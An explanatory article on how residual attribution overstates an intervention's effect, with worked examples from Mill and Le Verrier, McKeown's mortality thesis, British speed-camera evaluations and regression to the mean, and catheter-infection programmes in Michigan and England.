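# Attribution bias when unexplained outcomes are credited to a single intervention

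## How leftover outcomes come to be credited to one cause

Residual attribution estimates an intervention's effect by subtraction. An evaluator takes the change in an outcome, subtracts the parts that known causes explain, and credits the rest, called the residual, to one intervention or cause. People reason this way about road safety, medicine, economic growth and the behaviour of AI systems, often because it requires only a figure from before, a figure from after and a list of causes. But the residual also includes the effects of any causes the evaluator did not list, so the estimate is usually wrong, and more often too large than too small.

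Suppose a company runs machinery at many sites, and failures at one group of sites fall from 100 a month to 60. Engineers know that a software fix accounts for 10 of the 40 fewer failures. The company also introduced a safety programme at these sites over the same months, and its managers credit the programme with the other 30. But failures also fell by 20 at a second group of sites, which was similar in size and started from 100 failures a month but had neither the fix nor the programme. Perhaps demand was slack or old machines were being retired everywhere. Whatever the reason, the first group would have had the same 20 fewer failures without the fix or the programme. That leaves 10 for the programme, a third of what the managers claim.

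The managers' arithmetic was correct, and they accounted for the fix correctly, but they compared 60 failures with the 90 they expected from the fix alone when they should have compared 60 with 70. The figure of 70 is the counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been without the intervention, other things being the same. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so it has to be estimated. The managers estimated theirs from a list of known causes, whereas the better estimate of 70 draws on sites where the unlisted causes were also at work.

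The 20 failures that disappeared everywhere are a background trend, a change in the outcome that would have happened without the intervention. McKinlay and McKinlay's study of death rates in the United States, *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality*, has an epigraph that illustrates the mistake of crediting such a trend to an intervention: when the tide is going out, it is easy to believe that one can empty the ocean.

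### What the residual contains

A background trend is only one of the things that can hide in a residual. In general:

observed change = effect of the intervention + background trend + regression to the mean + change in measurement + other causes + interactions + chance

Regression to the mean is the tendency of units chosen for an extreme value to be less extreme when measured again. Measurement changes if, for example, the sites stop logging failures that staff clear within a minute. Other causes are events particular to the treated sites, such as a new supervisor. Interactions are the part of the change that two causes produce only together, and chance is ordinary month-to-month variation.

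The size of the error follows from a little algebra. Count improvements as positive. Let D be the observed improvement and E the true effect of the intervention. Let K be the true contribution of the causes that the evaluator subtracts, and U the sum of all the terms that the evaluator leaves out. Then

D = E + K + U

The evaluator does not know K exactly and subtracts an estimate of it, K\*. The residual estimate of the effect is therefore

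D − K\* = E + U + (K − K\*)

The claimed effect differs from the true effect by U + (K − K\*), the omitted terms plus the errors in the terms subtracted. In the example, D is 40, K\* is 10 and U is 20. The engineers correctly estimated how many failures the fix removed, so the whole error is the omitted 20. If the fix had removed 15 failures, the programme's true effect would be 5, and the claim of 30 would be wrong by 25. Strictly, the bias is the average of this error over many repetitions. The effects of chance then average to zero, unless chance helped decide which sites got the programme.

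Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. Counting failures at a thousand sites instead of ten reduces the random scatter but does not remove the background trend. Subtracting the effects of more known causes helps only if the evaluator has decent estimates of their sizes. If a cause accounts for 3 failures, leaving it out makes the estimate 3 too high, but subtracting 12 for it makes the estimate 9 too low.

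The residual overstates the effect when the omitted terms and the errors together add to the apparent improvement, and understates it when they reduce it. Suppose growing demand raised failures by 10 at the sites with neither measure, while failures in the first group fell from 100 to 95. After subtracting 10 for the fix, the managers would find a residual of minus 5 and might conclude that the programme did harm. But without the programme, the first group would have had 100 failures, because the 10 added by demand would have offset the 10 prevented by the fix. The programme therefore prevented 5 failures. A programme that encourages staff to report failures can also seem less effective than it is, because it raises the recorded count. Evaluators also understate an effect when they subtract the same improvement twice under two names.

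The tendency to inflate an intervention's effect comes from how interventions begin, not from the algebra. Managers tend to start a safety programme after a bad run, which usually includes some bad luck that will not repeat and some temporary strain that would have eased anyway. The alarm that led to the programme also leads to extra inspections and replaced parts, which may not be recorded as separate causes. All of this pushes the later figures towards improvement. Selection then adds to the bias. If failures rise, nobody has a positive residual to claim, so the claims that reach a board or a journal come disproportionately from places where the omitted terms happened to be favourable.

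This tendency has exceptions. A programme that starts early in a real deterioration will look weaker than it is, because the underlying conditions are still getting worse.

A bad run that both prompts the programme and makes a recovery likely is a confounder, a factor that affects both whether the intervention is present and the outcome, and so distorts the comparison. Confounders can also distort comparisons between sites. If head office had sent the programme only to sites with capable managers, those sites might have improved faster than the rest anyway, and the corrected figure of 10 would still be too high.

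Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, give an example from education in which a pupil's test score depends on class size, with a true effect β, and on unrecorded factors, with an effect γ. Class size and the unrecorded factors have a correlation ρ, and both are scaled to have a variance of one. A line fitted to the observed scores then has the slope β + γρ, which is the true effect plus an omitted term. Randomly assigning pupils to classes removes the term γρ because it makes class size independent of the unrecorded factors. In data from Project STAR, an experiment with class sizes in Tennessee, class size predicts 8% of the variation in reading scores but causally explains only 3%. An analyst who credited class size with all the variation it predicts would therefore overstate its causal share by a factor of more than two.

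### Mill's method of residues

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made this subtraction one of his formal methods for finding causes. The investigator takes away the part of a phenomenon that earlier work has traced to certain antecedents and concludes, in Mill's words, that "the residue of the phenomenon is the effect of the remaining antecedents". If A, B and C come before the effects a, b and c, and earlier studies have shown that A produces a and B produces b, the investigator concludes without a new experiment that C produces c.

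The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* relates this to a stronger procedure, the method of difference, in which the investigator compares a case that has the suspected cause with an otherwise similar case that lacks it. In the method of residues, the investigator infers the second case from established causal laws instead of observing it. If the outcome measures x₁ with the factor present, and the laws give x₂ for the same situation without it, the investigator credits the factor with x₁ − x₂. The managers' figure of 90 failures was such an x₂.

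The method gives the right answer if the list of causes is complete, the effect sizes assigned to the known causes are correct, and the effects add. The residue belongs to C only if C is the only antecedent left, and Mill granted that an investigator can never be quite certain of that. He therefore considered the evidence incomplete until someone had produced C artificially and tested it separately, or had derived its effect from known laws. People who use the method without having read Mill tend to skip this step.

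According to *Mill's Methods of Induction*, the difference x₁ − x₂ can be credited to the factor alone only if we assume that causes do not work in combination. Without that assumption, an investigator can say only that the factor produced the difference together with the other things present, and it might have no effect elsewhere. Mill's own example of effects that do not add was water, whose properties could not be learned by studying hydrogen and oxygen separately. Yet he held that the combined effect of social causes, however many, is exactly the sum of their separate effects. That is a strong assumption to make about a safety programme, which may work only where a software fix has freed the staff to carry it out.

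Even when effects add, they can cancel each other out. An upward pull of one ton will not lift a body that weighs three tons, but a scale under it will read one ton less. So an unchanged outcome is poor evidence that nothing had an effect.

Mill also criticised comparing the same case before and after an intervention. He considered whether mercury, which doctors then gave as a medicine, cures a particular disease. He called it "entirely unavailing" to compare the patient's state before and after the dose, because other causes have been operating in the meantime. Unless the doctor already knows how much each of those causes contributed, they may have produced the whole recovery, "independently or even in spite of the mercury". He thought comparisons between patients equally hopeless, since no two patients are alike in all respects but one. Randomised trials have since overcome this second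 problem, because they need only groups large enough for patients' differences to balance on average, but his objection to before-and-after comparisons still stands.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had both a success and a failure with this method. In the 1840s, Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets did not fully explain the motion of Uranus. Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet caused the discrepancy and calculated where it must be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle sighted Neptune within a degree of that position, as Sheehan and Misch (2016) recount in *A special centennial*.

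Le Verrier's other residual was in Mercury's orbit. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slowly round the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the other planets accounted for 527 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) and that another 38 were unexplained. Later calculations raised the unexplained part to 43 arcseconds, out of a total of 574 according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews.

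Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed some extra mass between Mercury and the Sun. At first he thought a ring of small bodies more likely than a single planet. A planet at about 0.17 of the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly Mercury's mass and would outshine Mercury, so observers should have noticed it during eclipses. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say that he had watched a small dark spot cross the Sun the previous March. Le Verrier went to question him, was convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan.

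Nobody saw Lescarbault's object again, including during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869. During the eclipse of 1878, the American astronomer James Craig Watson saw two reddish stars near the Sun that he did not recognise, though he later conceded that one might be a known star. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for Mercury's extra motion without another planet.

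The two inferences had the same form, and Le Verrier could not have told from the residuals alone which one was sound. For Uranus, the list of causes was incomplete, but the effects of the known ones were calculated correctly, so the residual was the pull of the missing planet. For Mercury, there was no missing planet. Newton's law gave a slightly wrong figure for the motion that the known bodies produce, which made K\*, the quantity subtracted, wrong as well, and the resulting error was credited to Vulcan.

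Astronomers could settle both cases by looking for the planet through telescopes, which gave them the independent check on the supposed cause that Mill had asked for. They found Neptune but not Vulcan. They took a long time to accept the failure, partly because Le Verrier's success with Neptune had, as MacTutor notes, lent the new hypothesis some credibility. Once the supposed planet had a name and an orbit, observers could also mistake a doubtful spot or star for it. Sheehan and Misch report that Le Verrier believed in Vulcan until he died.

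### McKeown and the fall in British mortality

Death rates in Britain fell a long way between the middle of the nineteenth century and the twentieth, and historians of medicine have argued for decades over the cause, which can't be observed directly. The physician Thomas McKeown doubted that his own profession deserved the credit, and he reached his explanation largely by eliminating others. According to a summary on the history site Brewminate, he first ruled out medical treatment because most treatments arrived long after deaths had begun to fall. He gave public health measures a small role because they acted on water-borne diseases such as cholera, which accounted for a small part of the decline, and not on airborne diseases such as tuberculosis, which accounted for most of it. He rejected the idea that the germs had grown milder as biologically implausible. That left the standard of living,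 and in 1962 McKeown named better economic and social conditions as the most important reason for the decline. His interpretation came to rest above all on improved nutrition.

An argument by elimination supports the last remaining explanation by weakening the case for the others. If McKeown had underestimated the effect of any other cause, he would have credited the difference to nutrition.

The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had underrated public health. Tuberculosis is an opportunistic infection that takes hold most easily in people already weakened by other illnesses. Clean water and sewers could therefore reduce deaths from tuberculosis by preventing those other illnesses, even though the bacillus does not travel in water. Szreter gave preventive public health measures an important part in the decline in mortality between 1850 and 1914, and stressed the work of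 local authorities in crowded towns. In *Rethinking McKeown* (2002), he added that the emphasis on economic growth and living standards had neglected a redistributive social philosophy that accompanied them.

Szreter's reply is persuasive about sanitation, but it does not show that better food had little effect. McKeown's process of elimination could not have shown how large that effect was. Any claim about its size needs direct evidence, for instance on whether towns that built sewers early became healthier sooner than towns with similar diets that built them late. Szreter called for research into how local public health initiatives related to local health.

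Medical treatment can have a large effect even if it accounts for a small share of a long decline in deaths. Tuberculosis deaths dropped in the late 1940s, when effective drugs arrived. The drop is barely visible on a curve that begins a century earlier, because most of the fall had already happened, but it was a very large improvement for patients at the time. Stratton and Thor draw the same distinction with wages: if all workers had the same education, education would explain none of the variation in wages, even if it raised every wage a great deal. How much of a change an intervention caused is a separate question from how well it works, but evaluators who reason from residuals often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

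### When the inference is legitimate

Residuals are still a good way to find hypotheses. Mill thought the method of residues produced more unexpected results than any other, because an unexplained remainder draws attention to causes that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The discovery of Neptune supports his view. Even the failed search for Vulcan began from a real anomaly, which later became early evidence for general relativity. The mistake was to treat the residual as a measurement of one candidate cause.

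Stratton and Thor quote a more modest reading from the statistician Andrew Gelman and the economist Guido Imbens. Incumbent politicians receive more contributions than their challengers. If a large gap remains after a researcher accounts for the candidates' quality, Gelman and Imbens conclude only that "it seems we need more explanation".

Residual inference can also support a firm conclusion when the list of possible causes is closed. Mill describes how Antoine Lavoisier heated mercury in a sealed vessel of air. The mercury gained weight and the air lost weight. Because the sealed vessel ruled out other sources, it was reasonable to conclude that the mercury had taken something from the air. Sometimes earlier knowledge closes the list. *Mill's Methods of Induction* gives the example of a plainly bacterial disease. If all but one of the species found in a number of patients are already known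 not to cause the disease, investigators can reasonably blame the remaining one. The list is not closed in this way for a company's sites or a country's death rate over a century, and anyone who claims that it is has to explain what ruled out the other causes.

Treating the residual as an upper limit on the effect requires weaker assumptions than treating it as the effect itself. The limit holds if the evaluator has good reason to think that every omitted term favours improvement and has not subtracted too much for the known causes. The managers in the example could have correctly said that their programme prevented at most 30 failures a month, which leaves open whether it prevented any.

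## Speed cameras and the crashes that would have fallen anyway

British police began using speed cameras in 1992, but the cost of running them and processing offences kept their numbers low. In April 2000 the government let eight police areas recover those costs from drivers' fines, and from 2001 it extended the scheme to the rest of the country as the national safety camera programme. Police forces, highway authorities and courts formed local partnerships to run it. *The national safety camera programme*, a four-year evaluation by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues published in December 2005, covered 38 partnerships with more than 4,100 camera sites. It reported that 42% fewer people were killed or seriously injured at the sites, or 1,745 fewer a year, and that collisions causing injury fell by 22%.

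These figures already allowed for the background trend. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) describes how the evaluators estimated this trend from the casualty figures for all urban and all rural roads in each police area, then projected each site's earlier rate forward. The programme's rules allowed partnerships to install a camera only where no other safety measure was obviously viable, so the evaluators did not have to separate the effect of a camera from that of, say, a new junction layout.

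But they had not allowed for how partnerships chose the sites, as their abstract acknowledges. Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, gives the guideline as four collisions causing death or serious injury in the previous three years. In many cases, those years overlapped substantially with the baseline period from which the evaluators measured the fall, so the run of bad years that qualified a site for a camera also counted towards its "before" figure.

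### Why a high count tends to fall

Suppose 1,000 equally dangerous stretches of road each have a long-run average of 4 crashes every three years. If crashes happen independently of one another, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. In any three-year period, about 800 of the stretches will record between 2 and 6 crashes. About 110 will, purely by chance, record 7 or more, with an average of 7.8.

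Suppose the council puts an empty camera box at each of those 110 places, and drivers take no notice. Over the next three years these places will again average about 4 crashes, because nothing about them has changed, but the council will record a fall of almost half.

Some roads are more dangerous than others, so part of a high crash count reflects a lasting problem and will persist, while the part due to bad luck will not. Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards*, compares this with championship golf. The ten leading players after two rounds of the Open have usually been lucky as well as skilful, and they score about four strokes a round worse over the next two.

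Collisions between vehicles and wildlife show the same pattern. In figures from the US National Academies, 55 sites with 10 crashes each in 1996–1998, or 550 in total, had 404 in the following three years, a fall of 27%. In a separate set of figures, 2,763 sites that started with no crashes later recorded 431 in total.

Subtracting the national trend does not remove regression to the mean, which remains among the omitted terms in the general bias formula. The trend covers all roads, where good and bad spells roughly cancel out, but the camera sites were disproportionately roads having a bad spell.

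Allsop found direct evidence that the baseline years had been unusually bad. Several partnerships supplied counts for the baseline period and the three years before it. Fatal and serious casualties or collisions at their sites had risen from 757 to 910, when the national trend would have reduced them to about 681. The baseline was therefore about a third too high for these outcomes, and it was about 9% too high for injuries of all severities. These partnerships were not a representative sample, so the figures indicate only the rough size of the problem.

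### The empirical Bayes correction

The standard remedy is the empirical Bayes method, which the road safety researcher Ezra Hauer set out in *Observational Before-After Studies in Road Safety*. It replaces the observed count at a site with an estimate of the site's long-run average:

expected crashes = w × (mean of similar sites) + (1 − w) × (observed count)

w = 1 / (1 + k × mean)

Here k measures how much the true averages of similar sites differ. If the sites are all equally dangerous, k is zero and w is 1, so the observed count contains no information about the individual site and the analyst should ignore it. If they differ greatly, k is large and w is small, so the analyst should mostly trust the count.

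The variance in counts has two parts. Chance contributes an amount equal to the mean, and real differences between sites contribute k × mean². Chance's share of the total is therefore w = mean / (mean + k × mean²), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + k × mean). So w is the fraction of the gap between a site's count and the mean that an analyst should expect to disappear.

Suppose a site recorded 10 crashes, similar sites have a mean of 4, and k is 0.25. The variance from chance is 4 and the variance from real differences is 0.25 × 16, which is also 4, so w is 0.5 and half of the site's excess of 6 crashes should disappear. The expected count without a camera is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If 6 crashes follow the installation of a camera, the naive comparison with 10 shows a fall of 40%, but the comparison with 7 shows a fall of about 14%. Three of the four crashes that the camera seemed to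 prevent would have disappeared without it. A difference between 7 and 6 at one site means little, so analysts add up the expected and actual counts over many sites.

The estimate also has to allow for trend. In *Statistical Advice*, a review of camera statistics for the Scottish government, Maher (2013) works through a rural site with 8 injury accidents in a three-year baseline and 10 in the eight years after a camera was installed. Accidents per year fell by 53%. Under the national trend, 8 accidents in the baseline would have become about 17.5 in the longer second period, which reduces the estimated fall to 43%. A model of similar roads predicted 6.12 accidents for the baseline. Averaging that prediction with the observed 8, with a weight of 0.24 on the prediction, gives a corrected baseline of 7.55. That implies 16.5 accidents in the later period without a camera, and a fall of 39.5%.

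In this example, correcting for regression to the mean removed less than four percentage points, because the site's count was only slightly above the prediction and the weight was small. Evaluators therefore cannot apply one standard discount to every before-and-after figure.

The formula also shows why a longer selection period helps. If officials had chosen the site in the first example using six years of data instead of three, the mean for similar sites would have been 8, and w would have dropped from a half to a third. The Department for Transport's *Use of Speed and Red-Light Cameras for Traffic Enforcement* (2007) recommended at least three years of collision data for choosing sites, and preferably five.

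Evaluators can avoid the problem if there is a delay between choosing a site and treating it. Crashes during the delay played no part in the choice, so they give a fair baseline. Maher cites an analysis of 906 sites with road safety treatments and a delay of at least six months. Accidents fell by 43% compared with the period before selection, but by 23% compared with the delay. This difference supports the empirical Bayes correction because it is evidence of a large regression effect that doesn't depend on a model of similar roads.

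### The evaluation's own supplementary analysis

Critics had complained that earlier evaluations of the programme ignored regression to the mean, so the four-year evaluation covered it in Appendix H, by Linda Mountain and Mike Maher. They needed the traffic flow and number of minor junctions at each site to predict its crashes, and relied on partnerships to volunteer the data. They received enough for 216 urban sites, 52 with fixed cameras and 164 with mobile ones. They also had data for 101 rural sites, but the available prediction models did not suit those sites.

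At the 216 sites, fatal and serious collisions fell by 54% from the baseline. Maher attributes 34 percentage points of that fall to regression to the mean, 10 to the trend and 10 to the cameras.

For every 100 collisions in the baseline period, about 56 would have happened in the later period without cameras, and about 46 did happen. The cameras therefore prevented roughly 10 of the expected 56, a reduction Maher gives as 19%. Without the correction for regression to the mean, the estimate would have been 50%.

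Opponents of cameras also misinterpreted these numbers. TheNewspaper.com's *UK: Government Study Admits Camera Benefits Overstated* (2005) said the benefit might be overstated by a factor of five, roughly the ratio of 54 to 10. But the government's headline figure already excluded the trend. The comparable figures for the sites in the appendix are 50% and 19%, so the benefit was overstated by a factor of about two and a half.

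Allsop gives the results by type of camera:

| Urban sites | Type of collision | Fall after allowing for trend | Fall after allowing for trend and regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | All causing injury | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed cameras | Fatal and serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile cameras | All causing injury | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile cameras | Fatal and serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |

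The correction for regression to the mean is much larger for fatal and serious collisions, the outcome ministers were most likely to quote. These collisions are rare at any one site, so chance accounts for more of the variation in their counts, and partnerships had used those counts to select the sites.

The government continued to quote the larger numbers. In June 2004, the Transport Secretary had credited cameras with all of a 40% fall in deaths and serious injuries in the three-year evaluation (Hansard, 2004). The Department for Transport's 2007 guidance repeated the later figures of 42% and 22%. It added that cameras still achieved "substantial and valuable reductions" after allowing for regression to the mean, but gave no figure for them.

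### What the correction leaves uncertain

The empirical Bayes method depends on comparing camera sites with similar sites, and Allsop doubts that the sites in Appendix H were similar enough. Its reference group was all classified roads with 30 and 40 mph limits in six counties, and its model accounted for traffic flow, length and minor junctions. Partnerships had chosen camera sites for other reasons too, such as a history of speed-related collisions, and police and engineers who knew the local roads then picked among the candidates. Allsop thinks such sites probably had higher long-run collision averages than the reference group. If so, the appendix attributed too much of the fall in collisions to regression and too little to the cameras.

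In the worked example, if the right mean for the site with 10 crashes were 6 instead of 4, w would be 0.4 and the expected count would be 8.4. The same 6 later crashes would then be a fall of 29% instead of 14%. Finding an appropriate mean is difficult, and Allsop cites an analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given one.

The sample was also unusual. Two-thirds of the fixed cameras were in Staffordshire, where the main analysis had found a 5% rise in people killed or seriously injured, compared with a 47% fall at fixed urban sites nationally. More than a third of the mobile sites were in South Wales. The split of 34, 10 and 10 is therefore strong evidence that regression to the mean was large, but a poor estimate of its size across the other 3,900 or so sites.

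Prediction models also go out of date. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, used a model built on data from 1980 to 1991. Because the risk of an accident had been falling by about 2% a year, they multiplied the model's prediction by 0.76 for a camera that began operating in January 2001. Without this adjustment, the expected number of accidents would have been too high, and the camera would have received credit for more than 13 years of falling accident risk.

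A corrected count at the camera site also misses any crashes that move to other roads because some drivers avoid the camera. To separate out this effect, Mountain and colleagues measured traffic before and after installation at 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. After allowing for trend and regression to the mean, they found that injury accidents within 500 metres of the cameras fell by 25%. They attributed 5 percentage points of this fall to traffic that had moved elsewhere and 20 to slower or otherwise safer driving, the only part that is clearly a gain for the road network as a whole.

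In the same study, fatal and serious accidents fell by 34% before any correction, by 29% after correcting for trend, and by 11% after correcting for both trend and regression to the mean. The 95% confidence interval for the 11% figure ran from a 26% fall to a 9% rise, so the data were consistent with the cameras having no effect on these accidents or reducing them considerably.

Subtracting the national trend can introduce an error in the other direction. Plowden (2006), in *Speed camera report underestimates their road safety effectiveness*, objected that the national figures already include the effect of cameras. If cameras made drivers slow down everywhere, the evaluators would have subtracted some of the benefit along with the trend. This is a fair point, but it cannot justify the 42% figure, because the national figures fell much too gradually to hide a benefit as large as the regression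 effect.

### How large the effect of cameras is

Speed measurements provide an independent check on the casualty figures, since cameras are supposed to work by slowing drivers down. Researchers have found that the number of people killed or seriously injured on a road varies roughly with the cube of its average speed. At fixed urban sites in the programme, average speed fell by about 16%, so casualties should have fallen by about 41% (0.84 cubed is 0.59). This is close to the 47% fall recorded after allowing for trend. At mobile urban sites, average speed fell by only 3.5%, which implies 10% fewer casualties, yet the recorded fall was 35%. Lower speeds therefore leave much of the apparent benefit of mobile cameras unexplained.

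Allsop combined this evidence with the appendix and the earlier crash counts. He judged that fixed urban cameras had reduced the number of people killed or seriously injured by 35–40%, and mobile urban cameras by 15–30%. His range for mobile cameras looks generous, since his indirect estimates were all between 10% and 13%. He defends it by arguing that partnerships chose places with speed-related collisions, where slower traffic should help more than usual. Across all sites, he estimated that cameras had kept about 1,000 people a year from being killed or seriously injured, well below the evaluation's 1,745.

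Later studies with different methods mostly agree that cameras work. In a second paper, Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) found that cameras reduced injury accidents by 22% after allowing for trend, regression to the mean and diverted traffic. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017) reports an average fall of 30% in collisions at 771 English camera sites, which a team led by Dan Graham at Imperial College London compared with 4,787 randomly sampled points on the road network. *Assessing the effectiveness of present and potential enforcement strategies* (Fawcett, Matthews and Hewett, 2025) estimates a 36% fall in casualties at 50 mobile camera sites in York and North Yorkshire, after allowing for regression to the mean and trend. Cameras that measure a driver's average speed over a distance also seem to work well. Richard Owen, a British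 road safety analyst, estimated the effect of site selection separately and found that these cameras reduced fatal and serious collisions by 36% and injury collisions by 16%.

Using data from ten partnerships, Maher estimated that cameras reduced fatal and serious collisions by 25% and less severe ones by 15%, but he found no significant effect on either in London. Transport for London had claimed in 2014 that deaths and serious injuries at its camera sites had fallen by 58%, but they had fallen by as much across the city over the same period. Maher also found that the unusually bad years that led officials to choose a site could lie further back than analysts assumed. For London, he had to go back five years to find a baseline unaffected by those years, whereas Allsop had recommended four. If an analyst does not go back far enough, the estimated effect still includes some regression to the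 mean.

The same kind of claim still appears alongside better evidence. Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025) reported on a study of New York City's cameras, which found that collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16% in the seven months after a camera arrived. The article then suggested that this could explain why the city's reported crashes fell from 88,613 in the first eleven months of 2023 to 77,855 in the same months of 2025. The cameras may well have contributed to that 12% fall, but the citywide total cannot show by how much, because it includes streets without cameras and reflects everything else that changed over those two years.

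## Catheter infections and a health system that was already improving

Evaluators of speed cameras could estimate the background trend from national casualty figures. Evaluators of hospital programmes often have no such figures, so they need a concurrent control, which is a comparable group measured over the same period without the intervention. Programmes in Michigan and England used much the same measures against catheter infections, and infections fell steeply in both places. Only the English programme had concurrent controls, and infections fell just as fast in the units that had not yet joined.

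### The Keystone project in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, through which hospital staff give drugs or monitor a patient. Bacteria can enter the blood this way, and the infection can be fatal. In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began a campaign against these infections as part of the Keystone project, a wider safety initiative. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*.

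The campaign promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies on a single cart, and staff followed a checklist. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies.

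The mean infection rate in 103 units fell by 82% after 16 to 18 months, from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). In their conclusion, the researchers reported a fall of 66%, which came from a statistical model that allowed for the size and type of hospital.

The study had no control group. Every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date, so the researchers could not assign units at random. Forty-eight units also had no figure from before the intervention, 40 because they started straight away and 8 because they did not report one. The missing figures do not explain the result, since the fall was even larger, at 85%, in the 53 units that reported continuously from the start.

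The lack of a control group is more serious. Pronovost and colleagues argued that units had started at different times, which reduced seasonal effects, and that infections kept falling the longer a unit took part. But staggered starts do not remove the effect of a steady decline across all hospitals, which would also make infections keep falling. The 66% reduction therefore includes any change that would have happened without the project.

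It is also unclear which part of the project produced the rest of the improvement. The same units introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme to improve safety culture and measures against pneumonia. When the project began, 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to chief executives about it, 64% stocked it on their catheter carts. Chopra and Shojania point out in *Recipes for checklists and bundles* that chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape can by themselves reduce infections about as much as the whole package did, though popular accounts often credit the checklist.

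### Matching Michigan

In April 2009, England's National Patient Safety Agency launched Matching Michigan, a two-year programme to bring the average infection rate down to Keystone's 1.4. Nearly every intensive care unit in the country took part. The agency used a stepped introduction, in which groups of units joined in turn and those still waiting served as concurrent controls. Units in the north-east went first, then units in the south and the rest of the north, and finally those that had been unable to join earlier. Each group had one training day on counting infections and another, some months later, on preventing them, so the agency could record each group's infections before its prevention training.

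In adult units, the rate fell by 60% over the 20 months analysed, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last. This comparison is rough, because the first figure came from only 15 units in the north-east and the last from adult units across England. But an evaluator who had only those two numbers would probably have concluded that the Michigan programme worked in England too.

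The evaluators used the stepped introduction to check. Their model can be simplified to:

log(infection rate) = a + b × (months since May 2009) + c × (months since prevention training)

The last term is zero until a unit has its prevention training. The coefficient b measures the trend that all units shared, and c measures any extra change in the rate of decline after training. Because training was staggered, units in the same calendar month had been trained for different lengths of time, so the model could separate the effect of training from that of a national campaign. If every unit had trained on the same day, a campaign that began that month would have looked like an effect of training.

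If training had sped up the decline, c would have been negative, but the evaluators found no acceleration. They also saw no one-off drop, which a change in slope might not show. Each new group joined with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training.

They also looked at an outcome that the programme did not target: catheter infections that patients already had when they arrived in intensive care. These infections fell in parallel with those acquired in the units, which suggests a cause that affected whole hospitals.

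National policy was a plausible cause. Hospitals had been required to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, since 2001, and these infections fell by 22% over the two years of the programme. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that the catheter practices had been government policy since 2007. The researchers spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units, including 17 in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practices in response, and five stepped up work they were already doing. The other 11 changed little, which makes it hard to credit the programme with most of the 60% fall.

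The programme may still have had some effect. The agency did not choose the order of the groups at random, and staff in waiting units could read about the measures on a public website from the beginning. Some may have improved their practice early because they knew their turn was coming. The evaluators accepted that the programme could have contributed to the trend, but they could not measure how much.

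### Fewer infections or fewer tests

Chopra and Shojania raise another possible explanation, that part of the decline came from a change in measurement. A unit finds a bloodstream infection only if someone sends a blood sample for culture. Doctors who believe they have made catheters safer may suspect an infection less often and order fewer cultures. This can lower the recorded rate without deliberate misreporting, even if the true rate doesn't fall.

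The programme's evaluators checked the records of 17 units, which had taken between 4.8 and 39.6 blood cultures per 100 patient-days. Differences that large could easily affect recorded infection rates. Outside reviewers agreed with the units' classification of positive cultures 94% of the time, which is reassuring about the infections that units tested for. But the reviewers could not find an infection if nobody had taken a culture, and each unit supplied only three months of records, too few to show whether testing declined during the programme.

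The evidence does not support Chopra and Shojania's view that altered measurement is even more plausible than a real background trend. The parallel fall in infections outside intensive care could have come from better hygiene or less testing, and a count of cultures over the full 20 months would have helped to distinguish them. A concurrent control corrects for a change in testing only if the change affects both groups equally. If only the trained staff had begun to order fewer cultures, the comparison would have shown a benefit from the programme that patients had not received.

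### Subtracting the change in the controls

When one group receives an intervention and another does not, the usual way to remove a shared trend is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

*Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study of American HIV clinics that fits this design. Some clinics joined a 16-month programme of meetings about improving care, and others did not. The researchers measured the share of patients whose treatment kept the amount of virus in their blood adequately low.

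| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in the programme | 41% | 52% | +11 points |
| Control clinics | 44% | 50% | +6 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +5 points |

The control clinics gained 6 points without the programme. If the programme clinics would have gained the same 6, they would have reached 47% without it, and the programme added 5 points. Someone who compared only the programme clinics before and after would credit it with all 11. The p-value was 0.18, so if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Working backwards from that p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +12 points, so the study is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as 11 points.

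The two groups can start at different levels, because any fixed difference between them cancels out. The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the intervention the treated group would have changed by the same amount as the controls. Evaluators cannot observe that counterfactual, but they can check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand, which takes several earlier measurements. In *How to study improvement interventions*, Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) likewise advise taking multiple measurements before and after the intervention when an evaluator cannot randomise.

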